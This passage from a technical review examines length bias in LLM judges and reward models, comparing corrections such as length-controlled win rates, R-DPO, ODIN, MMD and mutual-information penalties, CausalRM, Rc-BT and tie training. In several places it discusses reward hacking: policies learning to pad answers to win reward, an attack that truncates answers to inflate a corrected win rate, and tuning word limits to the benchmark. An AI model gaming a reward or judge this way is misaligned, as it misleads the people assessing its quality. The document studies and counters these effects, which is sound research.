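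This is an extreme case, since real answers vary in length for many reasons. The higher correlation with Chatbot Arena also suggests that removing useful information did not dominate the results in 2024. Still, the regression cannot show how much of the length effect is information. LMSYS acknowledges the same problem, giving the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and better. It planned randomized trials to separate the two.

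*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a case in which this kind of adjustment failed. The study examined a stage of style training that made a model's answers about ten times shorter and lowered a detector-based measure of disclosure. Adding log length to a regression of disclosure on training reversed the sign of the training effect. The researchers discarded that result because training itself had changed the lengths. They instead assigned target lengths and compared answers by target, which reproduced most of the gap in disclosure. They concluded only that a change in length was enough to produce most of the gap, because training might have produced it in another way.

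### Length-matched references

Another approach is to compare answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues, who attribute much of the judges' preference for longer answers to the information in them, built AdapAlpaca to do this. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one for each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference from the same band.

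To check the method, they collected human votes on GPT-4's answers under three prompts. In the third, called "Quality Enhancement", they asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Win rate of GPT-4's answers | Concise | Detailed | Quality Enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, usual reference | 10.8% | 61.6% | 66.7% |
| Judge, usual reference | 16.0% | 65.8% | 70.2% |
| Judge, usual reference, length-controlled | 35.2% | 54.1% | 49.4% |
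| Humans, matched reference | 29.6% | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Judge, matched reference | 28.4% | 55.4% | 57.8% |

With matched references, the judge and the humans differ by about one point. The length-controlled win rate differs from the human votes by 16 points on average, and Hu and colleagues conclude that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable.

That comparison is unfair to the length-controlled score because the score estimates the result at equal lengths, whereas the human votes in the first row are on answers of different lengths. Against the human votes with matched references, its average error is about 6 points, which is still clearly worse than AdapAlpaca's. Most of that error comes from the Quality Enhancement answers, where the regression may have removed credit for useful detail. This comparison is also approximate, because the references differ between the two sets of votes.

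AdapAlpaca comes closer to the stronger standard because it reduces the difference in length before the judge votes. A preference for longer or shorter answers then has less effect on each prompt. But its bands are 200 words wide, so an answer of 20 words and a reference of 190 count as matched. This may be one reason GPT-4's concise answers won less than 30% of comparisons against references by the same model. Lengthening an answer from 190 words to 210 also means it is compared with a different reference, and GPT-4 may write better answers under some word limits than others. Hu and colleagues note that expanding or shortening a reference can change its quality.

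Matching lengths removes the advantage of covering more by writing more, but a model can still win by conveying more in the same number of words. On the Tülu 2 models, DPO lengthened answers by about 80 words and raised the raw win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 points, depending on model size. Against length-matched reference answers, the gains were 3.2 to 7.0 points. DPO therefore seems to have improved the answers as well as lengthening them. The smaller gains after matching could reflect the removal of a bias toward longer answers, the loss of credit for useful information in the extra words, or the change of reference answers.

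### Selecting models on the corrected score

Developers who choose models by a corrected score have a reason to look for whatever the correction misses. Dubois and colleagues tested an attack that cut each of GPT-4's answers to a few characters unless it was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to short length and predicted many wins at equal length, so the corrected win rate was 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, with almost no effect on ordinary models.

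Developers can also raise the score in less obvious ways. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to obey word limits, then varied the limits in its prompts. Its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. The highest score was close to that of Mistral Medium, a stronger commercial model, and the lowest was about the same as the original Llama model's. Without a word limit, the trained model scored 26.5%, so choosing the best limit raised its score by two or three points.

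This doesn't prove that the judge was rewarding padding, because changing the word limit also changes the content, and a very short answer may deserve its lower score. But a developer who tries several limits and reports the best result has tuned the model to the benchmark, and the gain may disappear with readers who want a different length.

Yuan and colleagues argue that many prompts don't determine how long the answer should be. Their benchmark therefore adds a word limit to each AlpacaEval prompt, set to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49% of prompts. When an answer stays within the limit, the ordinary judge decides, so a model can still gain by writing right up to the limit if the judge favors long answers.

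Correcting the score also doesn't remove the bias from a model trained on the judge's uncorrected votes. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), DPO on GPT-4o's preferences led to an unexpectedly low length-controlled score on AlpacaEval. The resulting model's answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a model trained with a simpler rule, which preferred the answer from the larger of two models. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that training on GPT-4o's preferences made the model write longer answers, which the benchmark then penalized.

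### Comparing finished models

The corrections are most useful after training, for comparing models that nobody tuned to the corrected score. Correcting the average bias can then keep a verbose model from outranking a better, briefer one, and it takes little extra work because it reuses existing votes. Lamparth and colleagues point out that AlpacaEval and Arena also have an advantage over reward-model benchmarks because they evaluate answers that the models actually produce. But neither reports how other features, such as confidence or sycophancy, changed when a developer corrected for length.

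A careful comparison would give raw and corrected win rates side by side, with the mean answer length for each kind of prompt. If both scores rank the models in the same order, length probably doesn't decide the result. If the rankings differ, comparing answers within length bands narrower than 200 words can help show why. Arena's ranking code is public, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), so outsiders can refit the leaderboard with different style features and see which positions change.

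To make a decision about training, the developer needs to test the judge itself. Having it evaluate both original and padded answers against the same reference, separately for each kind of prompt, would reveal the opposite effects that cancelled out in the two-prompt example.

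## Length penalties and rewards trained to be independent of length

Correcting a leaderboard for length does not change the training signal. To keep a policy from learning to pad its answers, a developer has to change the reward or the loss. Some published methods apply a fixed penalty per token, some train the reward to have no linear correlation with length, and some try to remove every statistical association between the two. Even when training meets any of these targets, a policy can still gain reward from length.

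### A fixed price per token

The simplest method subtracts a constant α from the reward for every token. DPO has no separate reward to subtract it from, so Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, worked out the equivalent change to the DPO loss. They start from the objective

average of r(x, y) − α|y|, minus β · KL(π, π_ref),

where |y| is the response's length in tokens. The same steps that lead to the ordinary DPO loss then give the R-DPO loss:

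−log σ(m + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)).

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and m is the implicit reward of y_w minus that of y_l. The extra term gives less weight to pairs whose chosen response is longer. Each pair's gradient is proportional to one minus the sigmoid, and m is zero at the start of training. So with α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.5, and a pair whose chosen response is 100 tokens shorter starts with 0.73.

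At the ideal optimum, the implicit reward equals the reward ordinary DPO would have learned minus α per token. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.1, adding twenty tokens to an answer lowers its odds by a factor of about 7.4 relative to ordinary DPO, on every prompt. A single α therefore can't cancel slopes that differ between prompts, as in the 200-token example.

In the log-linear model used earlier for DPO, R-DPO lowers the weight on length by exactly α/β and leaves every other weight unchanged. This is the right correction if the bias is the same on every prompt and α matches it. But in the example of 1,000 pairs judged by unbiased annotators, ordinary DPO gave length no weight, so any positive α would create a preference for short answers.

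Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and on the Reddit summaries. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 80 tokens against 76 for dialogue and 38 against 35 for summaries, but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long on average. R-DPO kept the average close to the starting model's. The judge, GPT-4, tends to favour long answers, so the most useful comparison is between models with the same average length. In that comparison, R-DPO with a light KL penalty improved on the win rate of ordinary DPO with a heavy KL penalty by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. The length penalty therefore allowed the policy to learn more about quality for the same length.

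Park and colleagues also regressed the implicit reward on length. On the preference pairs used for training, they found little or no correlation, and a negative one when α was large. But on answers the policies wrote, length explained 30–46% of the variance in implicit reward, even for models trained with the penalty.

The second result is weaker evidence of a preference for length than it looks. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and on text sampled from the policy, each token adds zero or more on average. So the sum would tend to grow with length even if training had changed only the policy's word choice and not when it stops.

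Most other evidence for such penalties concerns average length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the DPO loss uses the likelihoods of long responses, and reports better performance with outputs 10–40% shorter. Penalties can have side effects, such as the overconfidence Lamparth and colleagues found in their penalty run.

### Zero linear correlation

A constant penalty also goes out of date. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, point out that removing the correlation requires knowing the covariance between reward and length, which can keep changing as the policy's answers change. They build the correction into the reward model instead. Their model has two outputs, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L, computed from the same internal features. The Bradley–Terry loss uses the sum of the two scores, and a second term is added to it:

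|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length),

where ρ is the ordinary linear (Pearson) correlation across a training batch. Minimizing this term drives the quality score's correlation to zero and the length score's correlation to one. A third term keeps the two outputs from using the same direction in the features. After training, the developer discards r_L and uses only r_Q as the reward.

Success means that a straight line fitted to quality score against length is flat on data like the training data. The score can still depend on length. Suppose the reward is U-shaped, and the reference policy writes answers of three lengths equally often:

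| Length in tokens | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Share of answers, reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of answers, optimal policy with β = 0.5 | 47% | 6% | 47% |

In this example, the correlation between reward and length is zero, yet the policy almost stops writing 200-token answers. The mean length stays at 200, so checking the mean would not reveal the problem either. Chen and colleagues found that rank correlations had also vanished, and they take this as a reason ODIN works better than a linear penalty. Rank correlations detect any steady rise or fall, even a curved one, but they are also zero here.

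ODIN also computes the correlation ρ between score and length over responses to different prompts pooled together. A reward model can therefore reduce ρ by scoring every answer lower on questions that call for long answers. This shift affects neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the policy. Sampling several responses to each prompt and subtracting the prompt's average from both score and length before computing ρ would prevent this.

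The experiments used 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked, and a reward model based on Vicuna-7B. ODIN's correlation was −0.03, and Kendall's rank correlation fell from 0.422 to 0.008. Accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.2%. Results on pairs of answers to the same prompt tell a different story:

| | Standard reward model | ODIN |
|---|---|---|
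| Accuracy where annotators chose the longer response | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy where annotators chose the shorter response | 39.3% | 45.4% |
| Share of all pairs where the longer response scores higher | about 78% | about 73% |

The last row follows from the other two, because annotators chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. ODIN scored the longer answer higher in nearly three out of four pairs, even though the pooled correlation between its reward and length was almost exactly zero. This isn't necessarily a bias, since in the example of 1,000 pairs, a judge of pure quality would pick the longer response 70% of the time, although the annotators picked it only 60% of the time. But it does mean that we can learn very little from the near-zero correlation about how length and reward are related among answers to the same prompt.

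The evidence that the resulting policies improved is better. Chen and colleagues trained many policies under different settings and compared the best scores at each average length. From 210 tokens upwards, ODIN's policies beat those trained on the standard reward, even when the standard runs could also use a length penalty and reward clipping. Eight students who compared policies of similar average length also preferred ODIN's. Matching policies by average length prevents a judge's preference for long answers from deciding the result on average, but it does not measure how the policies use length on particular prompts.

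### The same distribution of rewards at every length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, penalize more than linear correlation. They sort responses into bins by length and add a penalty for differences between the bins:

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′),

where the sum runs over all pairs of bins. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. With a suitable kernel, such as a Gaussian one, it is zero only when they are identical. Bringing the penalty to zero thus gives every length bin the same distribution of rewards, which rules out the U-shaped reward above.

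Training rewards to be independent of length does not rule out opposite effects on different prompts. In the 200-token example with the uniform penalty, a 250-token answer gains half a point on open-ended questions and loses half a point on factual ones. A 150-token answer does the reverse. At both lengths, half of the rewards are +0.5 and half are −0.5, so the two distributions match. MMD could detect that rewards in a bin near 200 tokens are less spread out, but variation in answer quality might hide this difference.

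Wang and colleagues aim for counterfactual invariance but settle for independence, because enforcing invariance directly requires the same answer at different lengths. They consider it very hard to turn a response of length 100 into an equivalent one of length 50.

The length experiment used reward models and policies based on Llama-3 8B and trained on the Alpaca preference data. When win rates over the starting model were plotted against length, these policies had higher win rates than policies trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty. A within-prompt check ranked 50 responses to each prompt by reward and computed the average length at each rank. As λ increased, shorter responses ranked higher.

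This check compares answers to the same prompt, so it shows that the penalty shifted the reward away from long answers in a way that affects training. It can't show whether the penalty was too weak or too strong. If quality were unrelated to length, a neutral reward would give every rank the same average length, and a reward that consistently ranked short answers first would be biased toward them. Averaging over prompts could also hide cases where long answers rank first on some prompts and last on others.

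### Independence overall and independence given quality

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of the penalty. The unconditional version compares all responses across length bins, while the conditional version compares chosen responses only with chosen ones and rejected responses only with rejected ones. The difference matters when better answers tend to be longer.

A reward that tracked quality perfectly would then be independent of length among answers of equal quality, but not overall. Forcing the reward to be independent of length overall overcorrects, as balancing the data can. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* similarly objects that the MMD penalty may push together the scores of groups of responses that really differ.

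The stronger standard compares answers of the same quality, so it goes with independence given quality. The conditional penalty approximates this by using the annotators' choice as a stand-in for quality. How good the approximation is depends on how often the annotators are right. Take the 1,000 pairs again, let the shorter response always have 100 tokens and the longer one 200, and give the better response in each pair a score of 1 and the worse one 0:

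| Average score from a perfect judge | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Chosen responses | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Rejected responses | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Responses of equal quality | equal | equal | 0 |

Even the conditional penalty would penalize this judge, which ignores length. The annotators in the example are wrong a quarter of the time, so the chosen response is not always the better one, and it is more likely to be the better one when it is long. If the annotators never made a mistake, the differences in the second and third rows would be zero. The conditional penalty is therefore the better choice when labels are reliable, for example when a program has checked the answers, but it helps only a little when they are noisy.

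Making a reward independent of length among answers of equal quality is still not enough to meet the stronger standard. Length can raise the reward on some prompts and lower it on others, and these effects can cancel among answers of equal quality just as they can overall.

### Removing information about which answer is longer

*Eliminating Inductive Bias* proposes a method called DIR that uses mutual information, a measure of association that is zero only when two variables are independent. The aim is to maximize

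I(preference; prompt and responses) − λ · I(preference; b),

where b records whether the chosen response is longer than the rejected one. Neither quantity can be computed exactly. For the first, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss serves as a bound. For the second, a small classifier learns to predict b from the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. The reward model's training then removes whatever lets the classifier fit the true values of b better than values taken from other pairs. The two steps alternate throughout training.

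Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the reward gap. In this respect, DIR's target is closer to what matters for a policy than ODIN's correlation or the MMD penalty. If the representations carried no information about b, the gap between chosen and rejected scores would have the same distribution whether the chosen response was longer or shorter, and the reward model would be equally accurate in both cases. Equal accuracy is the right outcome only when the labels are reliable. With noisy labels, as in the 1,000 pairs, even a perfect judge agrees with the annotators less often when they chose the shorter response.

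The label b also reduces length to a single yes or no. The U-shaped reward scores a chosen answer one point above a rejected 200-token answer whether the chosen answer has 300 tokens or 100. The reward gap therefore can't be used to predict b, even though the reward depends only on length. Mutual information can detect nonlinear relationships, but only those involving the label used to compute it.

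On RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the pooled correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. The researchers interpret the 0.533 correlation as a learned preference for long answers, but the chosen examples in the training data were shorter on average than the rejected ones (623 tokens versus 707, including the prompt). Some of the correlation may instead come from differences between prompts.

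RM-Bench contains more direct evidence. For each prompt, it has correct and incorrect answers written in both plain and more elaborate styles. "Hard" comparisons pair a correct answer with a more elaborate incorrect one, while in "Easy" comparisons the correct answer is the more elaborate one. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both.

| Strength of DIR's penalty | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
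|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Hard | 47.9% | 64.4% |
| Accuracy, Easy | 88.9% | 74.9% |
| Difference | 41 points | 10 points |
| Total accuracy on RM-Bench | 69.4% | 70.2% |

With λ = 1, the setting used in the main experiments, the reward model preferred the wrong answer in more than half of the Hard comparisons. Elaborate answers differ in formatting as well as length, so length alone does not explain the 41 points, but a large dependence on style remains. The stronger penalty removed about three-quarters of the difference.

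The researchers nevertheless chose λ = 1, because λ = 10 significantly reduced accuracy on RewardBench, and they describe the stronger setting as an overcorrection. They may well be right, since removing everything in a representation that predicts which answer is longer also removes some information about content. But some of the lost accuracy may have come from the model using style where it happened to agree with the labels, in which case losing it is a sign of success. A developer who tunes λ for accuracy on a general benchmark will tend to keep such shortcuts.

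Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained by PPO with the DIR reward averaged 679 tokens per answer on Arena-Hard, down from 754 before training, and won 54% of comparisons with the original model. Its average accuracy on nine other benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2%, while training with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per token lowered it to 61.4%. The researchers also added DIR's penalty to DPO and compared it with R-DPO. The DIR version won 49% of its comparisons with the original model and the R-DPO version won 47%, with answers of nearly the same length (685 and 691 tokens). None of these tests compared padded and unpadded versions of the same answer.

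### Separating features without naming length

ODIN, the MMD penalty and DIR all require the developer to specify length as the feature to remove. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* proposes CausalRM, which does not. An encoder splits the reward model's internal representation into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and the reward is computed from the causal part only. A second output is trained to predict the annotators' preferences from the non-causal part, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. Other training terms ensure that the two parts together preserve the original representation, and limit how much information each part can hold.

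Reaching this target guarantees that the non-causal part is useless for predicting preferences, but not that the causal part is free of spurious features. If length helps predict the annotators' choices, the adversarial term pushes length out of the non-causal part, and the preference loss favors keeping it in the causal part. Only the limit on information pushes length out of the causal part, and that limit applies to useful and spurious features alike.

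The reported results are better than this argument would suggest. On the measure described earlier, the spread of mean rewards across length bins on mathematical problems, CausalRM had the flattest curve:

| | CausalRM | MMD penalty | ODIN | CausalRM without adversary | CausalRM without the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across length bins | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

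The adversary and the split therefore both contribute to the flat curve. The test used only chosen answers, which are the correct ones in this kind of data, so it nearly holds quality fixed. This is an advantage over a correlation across all answers.

But the bins pool different problems, and harder problems usually need longer solutions. The other reward models' lower scores for longer answers could therefore come entirely from lower scores on hard problems, which would have no effect on a policy. CausalRM may have evened out scores between problems without changing the effect of length within each problem. Comparing correct solutions of different lengths to the same problem would settle this, and the researchers could easily sample such solutions.

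CausalRM's reward model was also more accurate, averaging 70.1% on the original test sets, compared with 69.3% for the MMD penalty, 68.8% for ODIN and 67.9% for a standard reward model. A policy trained with PPO on CausalRM's reward solved 91.8% of GSM8K problems, compared with 85.5% for one trained on the standard reward. These gains are a reason to use the method whether or not it removed the dependence on length.

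### Preference data and the policy's own answers

ODIN, the MMD penalty, DIR and CausalRM all apply their penalties to a fixed set of preference pairs. The policy may then produce answers unlike those pairs, as Park and colleagues' regressions showed for R-DPO. If its answers move into the longer half of the U-shaped reward's range, perhaps because thorough answers are longer, they will be where the reward rises steadily with length, and further training will lengthen them again.

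Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing a reward's linear reliance on a feature in an audit set does not remove that reliance on the optimized policy's responses. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted to another feature or overcorrected.

Recomputing the penalty during training, using several of the policy's own answers to each prompt, would address both the change in the answers and the constants added to each prompt's scores. Penalizing the squared slope for each prompt, instead of one correlation for the whole batch, would keep effects of opposite sign from cancelling. Neither method would separate the effect of length from that of quality, because the policy's longer answers may also be better. Separating them requires training on pairs of answers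 known to be equal in quality.

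## Matched pairs, ties and edits to the reward model's representation

A reward model trained with a penalty on a statistic can still respond to length in ways that don't affect the statistic. Other methods target the model's dependence on length directly. Some add training pairs in which only length or only content changes, and others edit the network so that its internal representation of length no longer affects the score. Most of these methods aim for something close to the stronger standard of removing the dependence, but they have mainly been tested on accuracy and win rates.

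### Pairs that separate length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, rewrite existing responses in two ways. A content-fixed rewrite changes the length but keeps the meaning, for instance by adding or deleting filler. In a length-fixed rewrite, the content changes, such as by substituting different information, while the length stays the same. They treat two lengths as equal if both fall into the same bin, out of five.

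Kim and colleagues first use the rewrites, which keep content fixed, to test a reward model for length bias. Suppose the model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to about B's length, producing A′. If the model prefers B to A′, they attribute its original preference to length. They also lengthen B and compare the longer version with A. They count a pair as biased if more than half of its rewrites reverse the preference. In about 50,000 pairs where the original label favoured the longer response, a reward model based on OpenLLaMA-3B was biased on 47%.

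For these biased pairs, they add two kinds of comparison to the training data. One is the comparison that reversed the preference, with B now marked as better than A′. The other marks A as better than A″, a version of A with the same length but worse content. This produced about 412,000 training pairs.

The first kind of label is questionable because it comes from the reward model's own preference at equal length, so any other bias in that model carries over. Also, if shortening A removed something useful, B may be better than A′ but not better than A. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to check that the rewrites kept the original meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1% of the content-fixed rewrites. Either GPT-4o-mini preserved the meaning in nearly all of them or the check was lenient.

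Both kinds of comparison also match the two responses in length. In the log-linear model used earlier for DPO, a comparison moves the weight on a feature in proportion to the difference in that feature, so pairs of equal length leave the weight on length where it was. A new reward model would not learn a preference for length from them, but a model that already had one would keep it. The results fit this prediction only in part:

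| Reward model | Accuracy where people chose a much shorter answer | Average accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 24.9% | 48.6% |
| ODIN | 46.3% | 49.6% |
| New pairs, trained from the base model | 50.8% | 48.6% |
| New pairs, existing model with all weights retrained | 49.3% | 50.6% |
| New pairs, existing model with a few added weights | 24.8% | 49.7% |

Training only a few added weights left the old preference intact, as the linear model predicts, but retraining all the weights removed most of it.

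A coin flip would score 50% in both columns, so the rise from 25% to 50% shows that the reward model has stopped favouring long answers on these pairs, but not that it now recognizes the better answer. The policies provide stronger evidence. On AlpacaEval, with Llama-2-7B-chat's answers as the baseline, the policy trained on the existing reward won 28.5% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the fully retrained reward won 32.6% with answers 45% shorter. Judges tend to favour long answers, so a higher raw win rate with much shorter ones suggests better content. This result is odd for a reward model that scores at chance on RewardBench, but the model may be more accurate on ordinary instructions.

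Kim and colleagues want a reward that changes with content and not with length, which is the stronger standard. Repeating their rewriting test on new pairs with the corrected reward model would check this most directly.

### Reward models that barely use the prompt

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested their six reward models on OpenAssistant comparisons, replacing each prompt with an empty one or a random one from the same set. The models still preferred the same response in 85% to 92% of cases. Their accuracy was 56% to 64% with the original prompts and 56% to 65% with the replacements. The models were therefore scoring properties that a response has regardless of the question. Length is an obvious candidate, since the chosen response was longer in 60% of the pairs, but clear writing doesn't depend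 on the prompt either.

*RRM* (2024) addresses this by adding training pairs that include responses to other prompts. In one kind of pair, a response to the current prompt is labeled better than a response to a different one. In the other, called a neutral pair, both responses come from other prompts and the label is a tie. The training loss therefore penalizes a reward model that scores the longer of two irrelevant answers higher. The developer doesn't need to know which features are spurious.

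The neutral pairs penalize every preference that doesn't depend on the prompt, including a preference for good grammar. A flexible network can also satisfy them by giving all irrelevant answers the same low score while still favouring length among relevant ones. Policy training mostly compares relevant answers, so the bias would still affect the policy. When Singhal and colleagues added pairs that included a response to another prompt, their policies did not reliably write shorter answers.

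*RRM* reports higher test accuracy and better policies, and *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also finds the method effective. Those results support using it, but they don't measure whether padding a relevant answer still changes its score.

### The same response under two prompts

Cai and colleagues' own method, Rc-BT, keeps the response fixed and changes the prompt. It adds a length limit to the original prompt and trains the reward model on two kinds of comparison:

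- For a chosen response, the added limit is one that the response breaks. The response should score higher under the original prompt than under the prompt with the limit.
- For a rejected response, the added limit is one that the response meets. The response should score higher under the prompt with the limit than under the original.

The two kinds have to be used together. Rc-BT compares scores across prompts, so adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores can change the result, whereas it doesn't in ordinary comparisons. With only the first kind, a reward model could succeed by lowering every score whenever the prompt contains a limit. When Cai and colleagues left out the second kind, scores fell even for responses that met the limit.

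To test whether the reward model judges content, they had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, so that the better response was longer in one version and shorter in the other. A model that used only length would score 50%. They trained reward models with the original comparisons alone, with ODIN, and with the original comparisons plus the new ones:

| Accuracy on rewritten pairs | Original data | ODIN | Rc-BT |
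|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 60.8% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.3% | 67.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.6% | 60.9% | 72.4% |

They also rewrote each chosen answer at three lengths, keeping the meaning the same. The ordinary reward model's average score rose with length, ODIN's fluctuated, and Rc-BT's stayed nearly flat. This measures dependence directly, although an average over prompts can hide increases and decreases that cancel out.

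A separate test measured how often the reward models gave the higher score to whichever of two suitable answers obeyed a length limit. The ordinary models scored about 50%, so they favoured long answers but could not apply a limit. Training directly on pairs with length limits quickly improved their accuracy on this test, but made their judgements of content worse. Rc-BT is meant to improve both. This aim fits the stronger standard defined here, under which breaking a word limit should reduce the reward, while extra words that break no limit should make little difference.

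The reason Rc-BT works is less clear. Each added comparison uses the same response twice, so it doesn't directly train the model for or against length in general, and the original comparisons are still in the training data. Cai and colleagues suggest that learning to recognize length explicitly keeps the model from using it implicitly. The accuracy gains are large enough to take this explanation seriously, but their experiments don't isolate the mechanism.

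Rc-BT also improved the policies. A Qwen2-1.5B policy trained with PPO on the 7-billion-parameter Rc-BT reward won 49% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, with answers averaging 277 tokens or words. The policy trained on the ordinary reward won 40%, with answers averaging 597. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with DPO, the Rc-BT version won 64%, while ordinary DPO and Park and colleagues' length-penalized version each won 43%.

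### What a tie teaches

Tie training discourages a preference for padding more directly, by training on an answer and its padded version and labeling neither as better. Each response is the winner half the time, so the average difference between winner and loser is zero for every feature, and ties have no mean bias. They also have no leakage, because the two responses don't differ in quality, so length can't correlate with a quality difference.

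Let m be the margin, meaning the implicit reward of one response minus that of the other. Averaged over the two labels, the loss is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is lowest when m = 0. In the log-linear model, the gradient with respect to the quality weights is zero. With respect to the spurious weights, Moya and colleagues show that it is

(β/2) · tanh(m/2) · d,

where d is the difference in spurious features between the two responses. For small margins, the gradient grows in proportion to m, and for large ones it levels off. If the policy already gives both responses the same implicit reward, the gradient is zero and the tie teaches nothing.

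A margin in either direction raises the loss, so opposite preferences on different prompts don't cancel. In the 200-token example, training on ties would push both margins left by the uniform penalty toward zero, if the model can adjust its response to length separately for each kind of question.

Ties also avoid the difficulty with balanced data, where the right split depends on how often better answers are longer. Suppose a developer adds t ties per ordinary comparison, with length gaps of the usual size. In the small-margin approximation, the ties add t to the mean squared length difference and change nothing else. Leaving out the factor 2/β again, the weight on length becomes

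(μ_length − c · μ_quality) / (1 − c² + t).

With the earlier values of 0.5 for the mean quality difference and 0.4 for the cross-moment, the weights are:

| Ties per comparison | Length weight, balanced data | Quality weight, balanced data | Length weight, winners longer by 0.4 | Quality weight, winners longer by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.238 | 0.595 | 0.238 | 0.405 |
| 1 | −0.109 | 0.543 | 0.109 | 0.457 |
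| 4 | −0.041 | 0.517 | 0.041 | 0.483 |

The same ties shrink a preference for either short or long answers, so the developer doesn't need to know which way the bias runs. In both cases, the quality weight approaches 0.5, its value when length has no weight. But the dependence on length only shrinks toward zero, and removing the last part takes many ordinary ties.

### Choosing which ties to train on

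That expense is the reason for *Selective Tie Learning*. Moya and colleagues train a model on the ordinary comparisons, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, and then train a new model on the comparisons plus the best ties.

Their more exact score estimates how much each tie would lower spurious energy, the mean squared contribution of spurious features to the margin. It accounts for how DPO readjusts all the other weights in response. Some ties raise the energy, because pushing down one spurious feature can make the model rely more on a correlated one. In simulations with a log-linear model, the estimate had the right sign for 99.8% of ties.

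The simpler score is the size of the margin, m, which takes much less computation. If differences between tied responses follow a Gaussian distribution with the same shape as in the ordinary data, a tie's expected benefit is proportional to m · tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 2 should then help about twelve times as much as one with a margin of 0.5. In the log-linear simulations, 100 ties chosen this way worked as well as about 300 chosen at random.

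The main language-model experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 5,000 ordinary comparisons and a pool of 2,000 ties. One task was the hotel choice described earlier, in which seven irrelevant details predicted the better hotel. In the other, the model had to prefer a safe response to an unsafe one, and the safe response usually contained more blue diamond emojis. A hotel tie replaced the seven details in a profile with those of another hotel, and an emoji tie removed the diamonds.

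| | No ties | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest margins | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels: accuracy when the details carry no information | 73.4% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| Hotels: accuracy when the correlation is reversed | 30.5% | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Hotels: mean squared margin on held-out ties | 27.4 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Emoji: accuracy when the diamonds carry no information | 71.1% | 77.5% | 81.3% | 84.0% |
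| Emoji: mean squared margin on held-out ties | 20.7 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

These results are unusually relevant to the stronger standard, because the squared margins measure the policy's own dependence on the features. Accuracy with uninformative features is a useful second check, because merely reversing the bias would not raise it but could raise accuracy under a reversed correlation. Accuracy in the original setting dropped only slightly. It stayed at about 98% on hotels and fell from 96.1% to 92.6% on emoji, where using the diamonds had previously helped.

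Even so, the remaining dependence still matters. With all 2,000 ties, the typical hotel margin is √0.48, or about 0.69. Since β was 0.1, training still changed the odds between two equally good profiles by a factor of about 1,000. To keep that factor below two, the margin would have to be below 0.069, a tenth of the best result. Some of the margin may be noise, which builds up on longer texts.

A developer who finds a bias in a finished model would probably want to continue training it with ties rather than retrain it from scratch. When Moya and colleagues tried this, accuracy improved but dependence did not fall. On hotels, accuracy with uninformative details rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but the mean squared margin also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. The emoji results were similar. Perhaps the additional training enlarged all margins, but enlarged those based on quality more. A developer who checked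 only accuracy would have wrongly concluded that dependence had fallen.

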